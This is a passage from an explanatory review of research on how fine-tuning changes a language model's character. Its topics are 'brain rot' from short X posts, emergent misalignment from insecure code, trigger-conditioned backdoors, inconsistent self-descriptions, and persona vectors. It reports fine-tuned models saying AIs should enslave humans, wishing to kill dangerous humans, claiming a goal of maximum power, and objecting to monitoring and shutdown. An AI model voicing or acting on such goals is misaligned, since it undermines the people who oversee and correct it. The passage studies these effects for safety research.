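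So a model can be trained heavily on a community's posts without the Assistant sounding like that community, provided that post-training follows. However, these were small models, and they were trained on 4chan posts mixed with clean text throughout pretraining. Concentrating the posts at the end could have a different effect. The ratings also measure offensive language, and a model could express a /pol/ user's opinions about immigration without using any.

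### Short, popular posts on X

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, started from finished chat models, so their work bears more closely on what happens to the Assistant. "Brain rot" is slang for the mental decline that people blame on trivial online content. The researchers drew on a million public posts from 2021 to 2023. Their junk set contained posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained posts of over 100 tokens with none of these.

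Each set had about 1.22 million tokens, the most the control posts could supply. That is more than 40,000 junk posts and at most about 12,000 control posts. The people who wrote the junk posts had little in common except being good at getting attention, so this is training on a style of writing more than on a community.

The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models, with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights. They made three passes over the posts and updated every weight. They then trained each model on 5,000 general instruction-following examples so that it would still respond properly to test questions. The comparison version trained only on those 5,000 examples.

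Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four. The table gives its scores from 0 to 100, including two extra controls that the researchers ran with the same amount of text. The reasoning test uses school science questions with a request to think step by step. For harmful requests, a higher score means the model gave more dangerous help.

| Extra training text | Reasoning | Long documents | Harmful requests |
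|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Clean web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Randomly chosen posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The paper's headline result is the difference between 72.1 and 57.2 on the reasoning test. It is less dramatic beside the row for clean web pages, because ordinary web text lowered the score by 10.6 points, about half of the junk model's 20-point loss. The junk posts lowered it by a further 9.4 points, so their content or form mattered. The gap is wider on long documents, where the score fell by 3.6 points after web pages and 22.9 after junk, though training on very short texts is an obvious way to make a model worse at handling long ones.

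### Skipping the reasoning

Xing and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the wrong answers on the reasoning test by type of mistake. The junk model got 501 of the 1,172 questions wrong and gave no reasoning for 75 percent of those answers. A model trained on short posts regardless of their popularity got 402 wrong and gave no reasoning for 30 percent of them, so the posts' brevity is only part of the explanation.

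When the researchers chose posts by popularity alone, training on the popular ones lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points relative to training on the unpopular ones. Choosing by length alone produced a difference of 10 points. It is unclear why popularity matters so much. The junk posts were angrier and more negative than the controls and used "I" more often, but none of these differences obviously explains lower scores on school science questions.

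The junk model may have kept its abilities and simply be writing like someone who posts one-liners and never shows their working. Some results fit this explanation. When the models had to answer the science questions without writing any reasoning, the junk model scored 41.6 and the control model 46.2, a gap of 4.6 points instead of 14.9, so much of the loss seems to come from a failure to use written reasoning. When the junk model revised its answers in response to criticism from GPT-4o-mini, its rate of skipped reasoning returned to nearly normal within six rounds.

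Other results suggest that the model also lost some ability. GPT-4o-mini's criticism included corrections of facts and logic, which supplied part of what the model was missing. When the junk model criticised its own answers, it skipped less reasoning but made more mistakes overall. After training on 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk posts, it still scored 17.3 points below the original model.

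Bad character traits can be much easier to remove. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the broad misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code. The models and tests differ too much for a close comparison, but if the junk model had only adopted a new persona, 50,000 ordinary examples would probably have helped more than they did.

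### The psychopathy scores

In the study's most striking result, Llama 3 8B scored 2.2 for psychopathy on a personality test without training on viral junk posts and 75.7 after training on them. The test describes everyday situations, offers several possible responses, and scores a model by how often it chooses the ones that express a given trait. The higher score may not mean that the posts made the model psychopathic.

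However, the model trained on the control posts, which were long and which nobody had liked or shared, scored 39.7. That accounts for 37.5 points of the 73.5-point rise, or about half. The researchers published no personality scores for the model trained on clean web pages, so readers can't tell whether this half comes from something common to posts on X or would follow almost any extra training.

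The scores also jumped around, which is hard to reconcile with a steady influence from the junk. A mixture of 50 percent junk and 50 percent control posts gave a psychopathy score of 29.4, lower than the control posts alone, while 80 percent junk gave 74.1. Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second definition of junk, based on GPT-4o-mini's judgment of each post's quality. This time 80 percent junk gave a score of 9.3, and the high-quality posts alone gave 25.8. By contrast, the reasoning scores under the first definition fell at every step as the share of junk increased.

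The other models showed nothing comparable.

| Model | Without posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

All four models scored higher on psychopathy after training on junk posts than after training on control posts, but the difference was under 8 points for three of them, so the evidence that viral posts make language models psychopathic comes almost entirely from one model. Qwen 3 4B scored much lower on psychopathy than before after training on either set.

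Xing and colleagues argue that the test is better than an ordinary questionnaire because it asks for decisions in concrete situations instead of self-descriptions. That is an improvement, but the model still picks from a list, and its choice has no consequences. A model that no longer reads the options carefully could also get odd personality scores. The harmful-requests test comes closer to measuring behavior, because the model has to write a response that someone could use.

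### Writing about AI safety

One independent project trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, to predict the next token in about 13,500 documents on AI alignment. Training used a memory-saving form of LoRA and took 11 hours on a single processor. The developer left out documents longer than 8,000 tokens, so the training set contained at most about 108 million tokens.

The developer reported that the trained model was somewhat more aware of safety and security. It also tended to start its answers by stating definitions and assumptions, like posts on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the risks of AI. The developer judged the overall effect to be limited. The project published no test scores, so this is an impression, and the developer could easily have missed a small shift in the model's opinions.

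The changes the developer noticed look like imitation, since people who write AI safety posts tend to state their assumptions and think about security. There is no report that the model behaved more like the deceptive AIs those people write about, but there is also no report of a test that would have revealed it. Researchers could test for this by giving the model a task in which it could hide a mistake from its user, and counting how often it did so before and after the training.

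The weak effect has several possible explanations. LoRA tends to learn less than full fine-tuning. Llama 3.3's pretraining data probably already included much of this material, just as the chat models in the subreddit studies had already learned about the well-known subreddits. Imitating the forum's writers and imitating the AIs they describe could also have had opposite effects, since a worried forum member would admit a mistake and the AI in a cautionary tale would not. The project had no second model trained on unrelated documents, which would have helped show whether the new habits came from the subject matter at all.

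Tice and colleagues ran a much more rigorous comparison, but they used machine-written text, and its effects may differ a lot from those of real posts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, models trained on machine-written bad advice became broadly misaligned. Human-written data had this effect only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Real posts are less uniform than machine-written ones, so they may be less likely to make a model adopt a single bad persona.

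### Dose, starting model and measurement

The amount of training text is a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Even at 20 tokens a post, GPT-4chan's training data would come to 2.7 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on a total of about 3.7 million tokens of junk over three passes, less than one seven-hundredth as many, but its scores changed far more than Yotsuba's did.

Qwen 2.5 7B allows a closer comparison, because frzr-labs trained the base version on /pol/ and Xing and colleagues trained the chat version on junk posts. On the same science questions, without written reasoning, the /pol/ model lost 2.8 points and the junk-post model lost 5.1. The two groups prompted their models differently, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that two million conversations, even unpleasant ones, exercise more of a model's abilities than 40,000 one-line posts.

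The step size in training, meaning how much each adjustment changes the model's weights, also affects the result. Xing and colleagues' junk-trained Llama model scored 71.0 on long documents at the original step size, 87.6 when they made the steps ten times smaller, and 11.6 when they made them ten times larger. Anyone comparing two models trained on the same posts would need to know this setting, since it can determine whether a model declines slightly or severely.

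The starting models limit what each project can show about the Assistant. GPT-J and the base version of Qwen 2.5 had no trained Assistant character for /pol/ posts to alter, so GPT-4chan and Yotsuba mainly show how well a model can learn to write as a board's members. The experiments on X posts and AI safety writing began with chat models, so they could have revealed a change in the Assistant. The Assistant did change in the X experiment, but the model also lost ability, which makes the change hard to interpret. The effects of training on AI safety writing were largely unmeasured.

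The studies differ in their tests as much as in their models. Most of the 4chan evidence comes from quizzes, which the models may have treated as unrelated to the board. Only the X study tested how the Assistant responds to dangerous requests, and there even training on clean web pages raised Llama's score from 61.4 to 75.2. If training the same model on the repair forum raised its score by 14 points, that would not show that the posts' content caused the rise.

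## What models say they want after fine-tuning

When a user asks a chat model what it wants, the answer is usually about being helpful. A small amount of further training can change that answer, even if the training text never mentions wants or goals. The best-known case used computer code rather than a community's writing, but researchers have studied it far more closely than any forum experiment. It gives some idea of how little text it takes to change the character a model presents.

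### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 machine-written examples. Each one pairs an ordinary request for code with a reply that contains only code, with a security hole that the reply doesn't mention. In one example, the request is for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets every user of the computer change the copy. None of the examples mentions misalignment.

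After this training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new coding requests. The researchers also asked it a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, including what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers, it said that AIs should enslave humans. When asked for one thing it wanted, a fine-tuned model could reply that it wished to kill humans who were dangerous to it.

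The effect was weaker in other models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers about 5 percent of the time, or 7 percent when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did not show the effect. One reader who downloaded the Qwen model asked eight questions in the code format and got only normal answers. At a rate of 7 percent, that would happen more than half the time.

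Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model to find out which part of the data mattered.

| Model | Training examples | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary requests, answered with undisclosed insecure code | 20% |
| Secure | The same requests, answered with secure code | None |
| Educational | Requests for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, with the same replies as the insecure model | None |
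| Jailbroken | Harmful requests, which the assistant accepts | None |

The results come from ten training runs of the insecure model and six of each control, so one unlucky run is unlikely to explain the difference. The jailbroken model was much more willing than the insecure model to help with harmful requests, but it did not volunteer harmful plans. Training on insecure code therefore produced something other than a readiness to obey bad instructions.

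### The same code for a stated reason

The educational model is the most informative control because it was trained on exactly the same replies as the insecure model, and only the requests differed. For example, a user might explain that the code was for a computer security class. If the models had learned only to produce certain strings of code, the two should have behaved alike. According to the persona selection model, they behaved differently because the request changes what the reply implies about its writer.

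Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this difference in the training signal. He took examples from both datasets and calculated the penalty on each token of the reply and the direction in which training would push some of the weights in Qwen's chat model. Examples from the same dataset tended to push the weights in similar directions, while examples from different datasets pushed them in unrelated or opposite directions, even though the code was the same.

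This is good evidence that the request affects what a model learns from a reply. It is weaker evidence that the two datasets have opposite effects on a model, because Giordani subtracted an average before comparing the directions. If that average covered both datasets, they would look opposed even if they merely differed. For example, 5 and 7 are both positive, but subtracting their average turns them into −1 and 1.

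### A new character or lost training

On the persona explanation, fine-tuning on insecure code makes the Assistant more likely to be a malicious character. The main alternative is that it weakens the model's earlier safety training, leaving the model closer to the base model, which learned from a great deal of boastful, angry and violent writing. The model would then have lost some of its polite habits without taking on malicious aims.

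*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* (2025) reports a repeat of the GPT-4o experiment and favours erosion as the explanation. The insecure model said that if it ruled the world, it would make kindness mandatory and open "empathy centers". When a user introduced herself as a Muslim woman and asked what it thought of God, it answered partly as a Muslim itself, as if it were continuing her text. It gave no response to some questions. The researchers also collected 100 responses each from the original GPT-4o and the insecure model, using prompts about religion and drunkenness. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rated the insecure model's responses as far more likely to have been written by a human.

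One of the original researchers objected that the comparison left out the secure and educational models. All the fine-tuned models had become less coherent, including the one trained on secure code, which never became misaligned. The replication would support the erosion explanation only if it showed that the insecure model resembles a base model more than the secure model does, and it didn't test that.

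The replication team also acknowledged some results that erosion does not explain well. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences alone, which were full of numbers such as 666 and 911. This too produced some misaligned answers, though they depended more on the format of the question. It is hard to see why these numbers in particular would erode a model's good behavior.

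Giordani's other experiments support the erosion explanation. He measured the probability of the wish to kill dangerous humans under three versions of Qwen: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after training on insecure code. The base and insecure models gave it similar probabilities, both much higher than the chat model's. After the words "I wish I could", the chat model's likely continuations included "help" and "provide", while those of the other two also included "control" and "erase". The insecure model resembled the chat model in its early layers and became more like the base model in the later ones.

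These comparisons again include no model trained on secure code, so some of the drift could result from any narrow training. The probabilities don't separate the two explanations either, because a base model can write a villain's lines, and a chat model that had started to play a villain would also assign those lines a higher probability.

A more direct test is to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model one question at a time. If fine-tuning only exposes the base model, the two should do badly on the same questions and to about the same degree, whichever narrow dataset was used. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compares seven fine-tuned Qwen models with the base model on 320 questions meant to bring out harmful answers. All seven scored differently from the base model overall. Six had scores that correlated with the base model's across questions,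 but the average correlation was only 0.3, or about 9 percent of the variation. The pattern of bad answers also depended on the narrow dataset. The base model needed a different prompt format, which may have weakened the correlation, but erosion alone still leaves a good deal unexplained.

Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. On unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. This is the strongest evidence against pure erosion, because the model could not have behaved normally if its safety training had not survived. The quick recovery described earlier, after only 200 harmless examples, also suggests that fine-tuning suppressed the Assistant's usual character rather than destroying it. OpenAI researchers also found an internal "toxic persona" feature that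 controls the misalignment.

Still, narrow training does some damage whatever it contains. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, researchers gave models a persona and then gave them each item of a questionnaire ten times. A measure of how well the repeated answers agreed fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code, and by 60 percent after secure code. Answers that varied usually moved by one point on a six-point scale after secure code, but often by two or more after insecure code. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall detectably.

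The most likely account combines the two explanations. Narrow training of any kind weakens the Assistant's habits, and the content of the training text influences which character the model takes on instead.

How long and how intensively a model trains also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally rose as a model fitted the narrow data more closely. Changing the schedule of step sizes made little difference. When two runs used the same data, a run that fitted it at least as well as the other scored at most 2 to 5 points better out of 100 on the larger sets of questions. Two forums can therefore appear to affect a model differently only because the model learned one more thoroughly.

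### Villains from the web and answers from a forum

Language models wrote the insecure code and most of the bad advice used in later experiments, so it is uncertain whether human writing has the same effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated internal features linked to misaligned answers (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They found descriptions of villains on fan sites, stories of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing.

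The researchers selected 1,000 of these documents for each of three models. They had one model write a user request to fit each document and another clean up the document's formatting, then trained on the pairs with the document as the assistant's reply. At most 4.6 percent of a model's answers were misaligned, and the model with that rate also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. When GPT-4o mini instead wrote new requests and replies inspired by the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4 percent, with under 10 percent of answers incoherent. The same model's rate was 4 percent when the new pairs were inspired by randomly chosen documents, so the villainous subject matter contributed more than half of the effect.

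Vetter and colleagues suggest that either the form of the replies or the way language models phrase things matters. The layout alone cannot explain the difference, since both sets had requests and replies. But GPT-4o mini's replies read like answers, so they were better evidence about how the Assistant talks than a fan page about a villain, which doesn't read like an answer even with a question placed above it.

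Zhang and colleagues did get broad misalignment from human writing. They trained two models on answers to chemistry questions from a public archive of question-and-answer forums, one on the most upvoted answers and the other on the most downvoted. Both became broadly misaligned, the one trained on downvoted answers more so. These texts may have worked where the villain texts failed because they were answers to questions. The result for the upvoted answers also fits erosion, because a well-liked explanation of a chemical reaction contains no hint of malice.

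The repair forum is more like the chemistry archive than the fan pages. Oldspanner's posts mostly answer questions, so a developer could turn them into assistant replies with very little editing.

### Self-descriptions that don't match behaviour

If the misaligned answers come from a single malicious character, that character should describe itself consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, using six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each fine-tuned on a different narrow dataset. They showed each copy descriptions of a responsible AI and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled more.

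The copies trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice picked the harmful AI at least 96 percent of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice picked the responsible AI every time. But when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each of 350 questions, the security copies gave harmful answers to 97 percent of the questions and the legal copies to 92 percent, about the same as the copies that called themselves harmful.

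Another test checked whether the copies could recognise their own answers. Each copy was given one of its answers and an invented alternative, and chose the one it would be more likely to write. The financial copy picked its own answer 99 percent of the time when that answer was harmful. The insecure-code copy picked its own answer 97 percent of the time when it was harmless, but only 14 percent of the time when it was harmful. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same difference between datasets, though a smaller one.

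The three copies that always chose the description of a responsible AI over the harmful one had still moved somewhat toward calling themselves misaligned. When asked to rate themselves on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

It is unclear what separates the two groups of datasets. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training changes the traits behind harmful behaviour without changing the traits behind self-description. A developer who relied on interviews would have approved the legal-advice model, one of the most harmful of the six.

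### Asking the same question twenty times

A model's stated goal should also stay the same when the question is repeated. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., October 2026) tested this by asking each model 175 questions, 20 times each, in separate conversations. Two of the team had worked on the earlier experiment with political answers to economics questions.

A model that isn't confused may still vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the options. The researchers therefore chose short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, such as whether a person who has had four beers should drive home. They also allowed open answers, so a model with no view could say so every time and still count as consistent.

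Claude Opus 4.8 sorted each set of 20 answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the spread is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

and eᴴ gives the effective number of positions. Twenty compatible answers make one position, and an even split between two groups makes two. If 19 answers agree and one contradicts them, the result is about 1.2.

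The 16 ordinary chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions. Each kept to one position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code had about 2.4 positions. Adding written reasoning to its training examples reduced this to about 1.9.

The original GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers all 20 times it was asked who it was, while the version fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. The researchers also asked the fine-tuned version whether it had goals its developers had not intended, and a user could not predict its next answer from the last. In one answer, it said that it always strove for maximum power and that its core goal was to discredit its developers. In another, it said that it wanted to make the world a better place and would break rules to do so.

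The insecure-code model also lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test, so general damage may explain some of its contradictions. But other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without losing any mathematical ability. One was trained on harmless-looking personal facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It often identified itself as Hitler, as earlier researchers had reported, but when the user asked "Who am I?", it was just as likely to answer Hitler. Training seems to have given it a strong association with Hitler more than a stable character.

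These results suggest that a model with a 20 percent rate of misaligned answers may have several possible characters and draw a different one in each conversation, as in the game of twenty questions described earlier. It is therefore misleading to describe the model as having a hidden goal that appears a fifth of the time. Such a model would still not be safe, because once it has stated a goal, its later text has to be consistent with that goal. A goal that appears in one conversation in five could therefore last through a long task. Graham and colleagues tested single questions, so they did not rule this out.

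Mixing the political economics answers with an equal number of harmless examples helped. The resulting models were as consistent as the original, though the researchers ran only a few trials of this kind. If the result holds for forum posts, training on a community's posts together with ordinary conversations may produce a more consistent Assistant than training on the posts alone.

### Training a model to say what it does not believe

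Communities often hold beliefs that contradict what a model has already learned. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model trains on false but harmless answers. The paper defines a model's belief as either how much more probability the model gives to a true answer than to a false one, or how a simple classifier labels the model's internal activity when it processes each answer.

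The researchers had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite each answer several times to make it worse. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the lowest level puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level.

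When the model was trained on mildly wrong mathematics, 4 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60 percent when it was trained on the most wrong mathematics. The same pattern appeared in the other three subjects, mostly without much loss of general ability. After training, the models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still assigned a higher probability to the true answer in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true causes the misalignment.

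The persona explanation would predict much the same result. Someone who says the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid may be mistaken, but someone who says it is in the Gulf of Mexico is joking or lying. Training a model on the second kind of answer gives it evidence that the Assistant says things it knows to be false, and such a character may be untrustworthy in other ways.

A second experiment kept the false claim the same and changed only how it was taught. The researchers chose 12 facts about current events that the model already believed and generated two sets of false answers about each. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent story in which the false version was true. They removed these instructions before training. For 11 of the 12 facts, the answers based on a coherent story caused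 less misalignment than the others, and they generally weakened the model's belief in the real fact more. Ordinary content filters could not have warned anyone about either set, since one flagged at most 2.2 percent of the examples and another at most 1.2 percent.

Forum members usually believe what they write and give reasons for it, so their posts are more like a coherent story than a bare assertion. Training on a forum's sincere mistakes may therefore change the Assistant's general character less than training on the same mistakes written as confident one-line answers. A board such as /pol/, where many posts are insincere, could have a worse effect. Both suggestions go beyond the evidence, because the experiments used LoRA to fine-tune models on short questions and answers, not raw threads.

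Forum posts also contain many denials. *Negation Neglect* (2026) concerns models that miss the "not" in training documents. A model with this weakness could be trained on many posts insisting that AI assistants would not resist being switched off, and learn to associate assistants with resisting. But the failure cannot be universal, because models trained on the alignment documents that Tice and colleagues used chose bad actions less often, even though many of those documents show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it.

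### Wishes and identities that nobody wrote

A model can also state wishes that its training text does not contain. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text claiming consciousness. According to Weckauff and colleagues, the assistant in the 600 examples also claimed to have feelings, but still called itself an AI. After fine-tuning, the models said they disliked having their reasoning monitored, felt sad about being shut down, and wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, none of which appeared in the training text. They remained cooperative on practical tasks, so they expressed these wishes mainly in words.

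The models presumably filled in the wishes from what people have written about conscious machines, just as the Claude model described at the start filled in a secret goal of making paperclips. Training on a forum whose posts treat AIs as conscious might likewise lead the Assistant to say, for example, that it fears being switched off, even if no member ever wrote that.

A model's statements about itself can also affect other models that train on them. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) took a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and similar matters, collected its answers to questions about itself, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on those answers. The fresh copy became misaligned at a slightly higher rate than the first. The increase appeared in tests of how it acted as an agent, while its conversation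 stayed relatively normal. Training on self-descriptions from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

*What am I, if not an AI?*, an experiment published on LessWrong in May 2026, used reinforcement learning to train two small chat models not to call themselves AIs, without giving them another identity. The training used about 200 questions such as "What are you?", and another model scored the answers. Avoiding references to being an AI counted for 60 percent of the reward, and being engaging and being coherent counted for 20 percent each.

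Mistral 7B took on the persona of a Catholic woman, usually called Maria and usually an immigrant to the United States or the child of immigrants. Llama 3.1 8B gave a different identity each time it was asked what it was, nearly always an outdoor worker from the United States. When asked to describe an ordinary day, it consistently answered as a park ranger called Emily. Both models denied being artificial when asked directly.

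These identities depended heavily on the question. Mistral always said it was a house cat when asked what it was if not human, while Llama named various wild animals. When asked what sort of artificial being it was if not an AI, Llama described a cyborg with an invented medical history, and Mistral still answered that it was Maria. Mistral's answers were much steadier than the insecure-code model's, but a consistent answer to one question did not mean that the model had a consistent idea of itself.

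The reward helped create Maria and Emily, rather than only revealing characters already present beneath the Assistant. Before the researcher added points for being engaging, the models gave flat denials and evasive answers. Claiming to be a cook or a park ranger may also be a safer way to avoid sounding like software than claiming to be a programmer. The researcher trained each model only once and sampled it many times, so a second run might have produced a different persona.

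On 35 questions about politics and society, the original models mostly avoided giving a view. The retrained models answered directly and moved toward the progressive side on most topics, which doesn't fit the stereotype of rural American workers. One reader of the post proposed that the models had always had these leanings and stopped hiding them when they stopped playing the Assistant. If so, training a model on a forum could lead it to express opinions that none of the forum's members hold, simply because the training made it less reserved.

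## Measurements inside the model

A model's description of itself can be badly wrong. The harmful legal-advice model, for example, called itself responsible. Some researchers therefore look at what happens inside the network while it generates text.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. The activations depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. A list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and some directions in that space have a recognisable meaning. Moving the activations along one direction might make the model's text ruder, and moving them the opposite way might make it more polite. If a character trait has such a direction, researchers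 can use the activations to check whether training has moved the Assistant along it, without asking the Assistant any questions.

### Computing a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a simple way to find these directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They compared a chat model's activations when it wrote with a certain trait to its activations when it wrote with the opposite trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues adapted the method to base models, for example to find an "evil" vector.

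The researchers first gave the model a description of a man called Alex, who enjoys making people suffer in one version and is kind and ethical in the other. They then added the start of a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside, and the model wrote what came next. They used 20 situations and five wordings of the description. Another model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 on how well it showed the intended character and on how much sense it made, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both.

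They then averaged the activations at one layer over the text of the evil continuations, did the same for the kind ones, and subtracted:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻,

where h̄⁺ is the average for text showing the trait, h̄⁻ is the average for text showing its opposite, and v is the persona vector. Suppose a tiny model had only three numbers per token. If the evil average were (4, 1, 2) and the kind average (1, 1, −2), the persona vector would be (3, 0, 4). The second number plays no part because it is the same in both averages.

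Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes is called steering. Chen and colleagues added a plain multiple of v. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled it to the usual size of the activations, so that they could compare models at different points in training:

h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖.

Here h is the activation, ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c sets the strength of the steering. In the example, ‖v‖ is 5. If μ is 20 and c is 0.5, steering adds (6, 0, 8) at every token of the reply. In one test on an early version of a real model, the text began with a character named Alex who had to deal with business competitors. Without steering, the model wrote that Alex would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

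Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but the behaviour may normally have another cause. The evidence is stronger if the direction is also active when the behaviour occurs without steering, and if suppressing the direction makes the behaviour less common.

The model has more than one "evil" direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed evil vectors from character descriptions, short stories and dialogues. The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 for each pair (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). All three made the model write more evil text, though of somewhat different kinds. The average effect was modest. The vector from character descriptions raised the finished base model's average evil score from about 2 to about 14 out of 100, with wide variation between answers.

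The method can also miss a trait that the model can express. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to compute vectors for 53 traits in two chat models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the evil examples, so they had no examples to average. But a vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the same model worked in the original. In both models, steering hardly changed the nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, because the models already showed them strongly. A weak response to steering can therefore mean either that the model already shows the trait or that it resists it, and distinguishing the two requires checking how the model behaves without steering.

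### When the directions form

If character traits come from pretraining, their directions should exist in the model before it is trained as an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on 17 versions of Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight model, saved between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into training. In each version, they tried to compute directions for four traits: evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous.

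Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. The evil vector reached roughly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end. The researchers suggest this is because evil characters are common online and easy to write, while humour takes more skill. The traits may have formed earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. When used for steering, the real vectors had three to ten times as much effect as random vectors of the same size or vectors computed from shuffled examples.

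Vectors from early in pretraining also worked on the finished assistant, even though the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity near zero.

The early vectors weakened at different stages of post-training. Training on example conversations reduced the effect of only the impolite vector, which makes sense because the examples are polite. The evil and sycophantic vectors lost much of their effect only after preference training, and reinforcement learning made little further difference. Toxicity in the models pretrained partly on 4chan followed a similar pattern.

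Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves these directions in place and changes how strongly the model expresses them. This fits the persona selection model, but supports it less directly than it may seem. Any capable assistant can write a villain's lines in a story, so it must keep some way of representing villains. The model may not use that representation when it writes the Assistant.

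The results also differed somewhat in Apertus, a second open model with 8 billion weights. The impolite and sycophantic vectors mostly worked on its finished assistant, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect. The evidence that early vectors survive post-training is therefore weaker for evil than for the other two traits. Apertus also has no saved version from before 210 billion tokens, about 1.4 percent of its training, so researchers cannot use it to confirm how early the directions form.

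### The toxic persona feature

Researchers have to choose a trait before they can compute a persona vector. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, looked for what fine-tuning had changed without guessing in advance. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. The dictionary for GPT-4o was learned from the base model's activations on pretraining text. It had 2.1 million directions, called features, and the autoencoder used 64 of them for each token.

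The team fine-tuned nine copies of GPT-4o, one on insecure code and eight on obviously bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. All nine became broadly misaligned. The researchers gave the original model and the copies the same 44 questions and identified the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the copies. They then steered the original model with these features and found that ten had a strong effect on misalignment.

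The most effective feature was one the team named "toxic persona". In an open collection of web pages, the text that activated it most strongly was mainly quotations from morally questionable people. One example is a transcript of German airmen in the Second World War joking about their attacks. In chats, the feature activated strongly on jailbreaks that prompted the model to play an immoral character, and less strongly on other jailbreaks. This is why the researchers describe it as a kind of character instead of a single trait such as rudeness. Several of the other features corresponded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice and sarcastic fictional characters.

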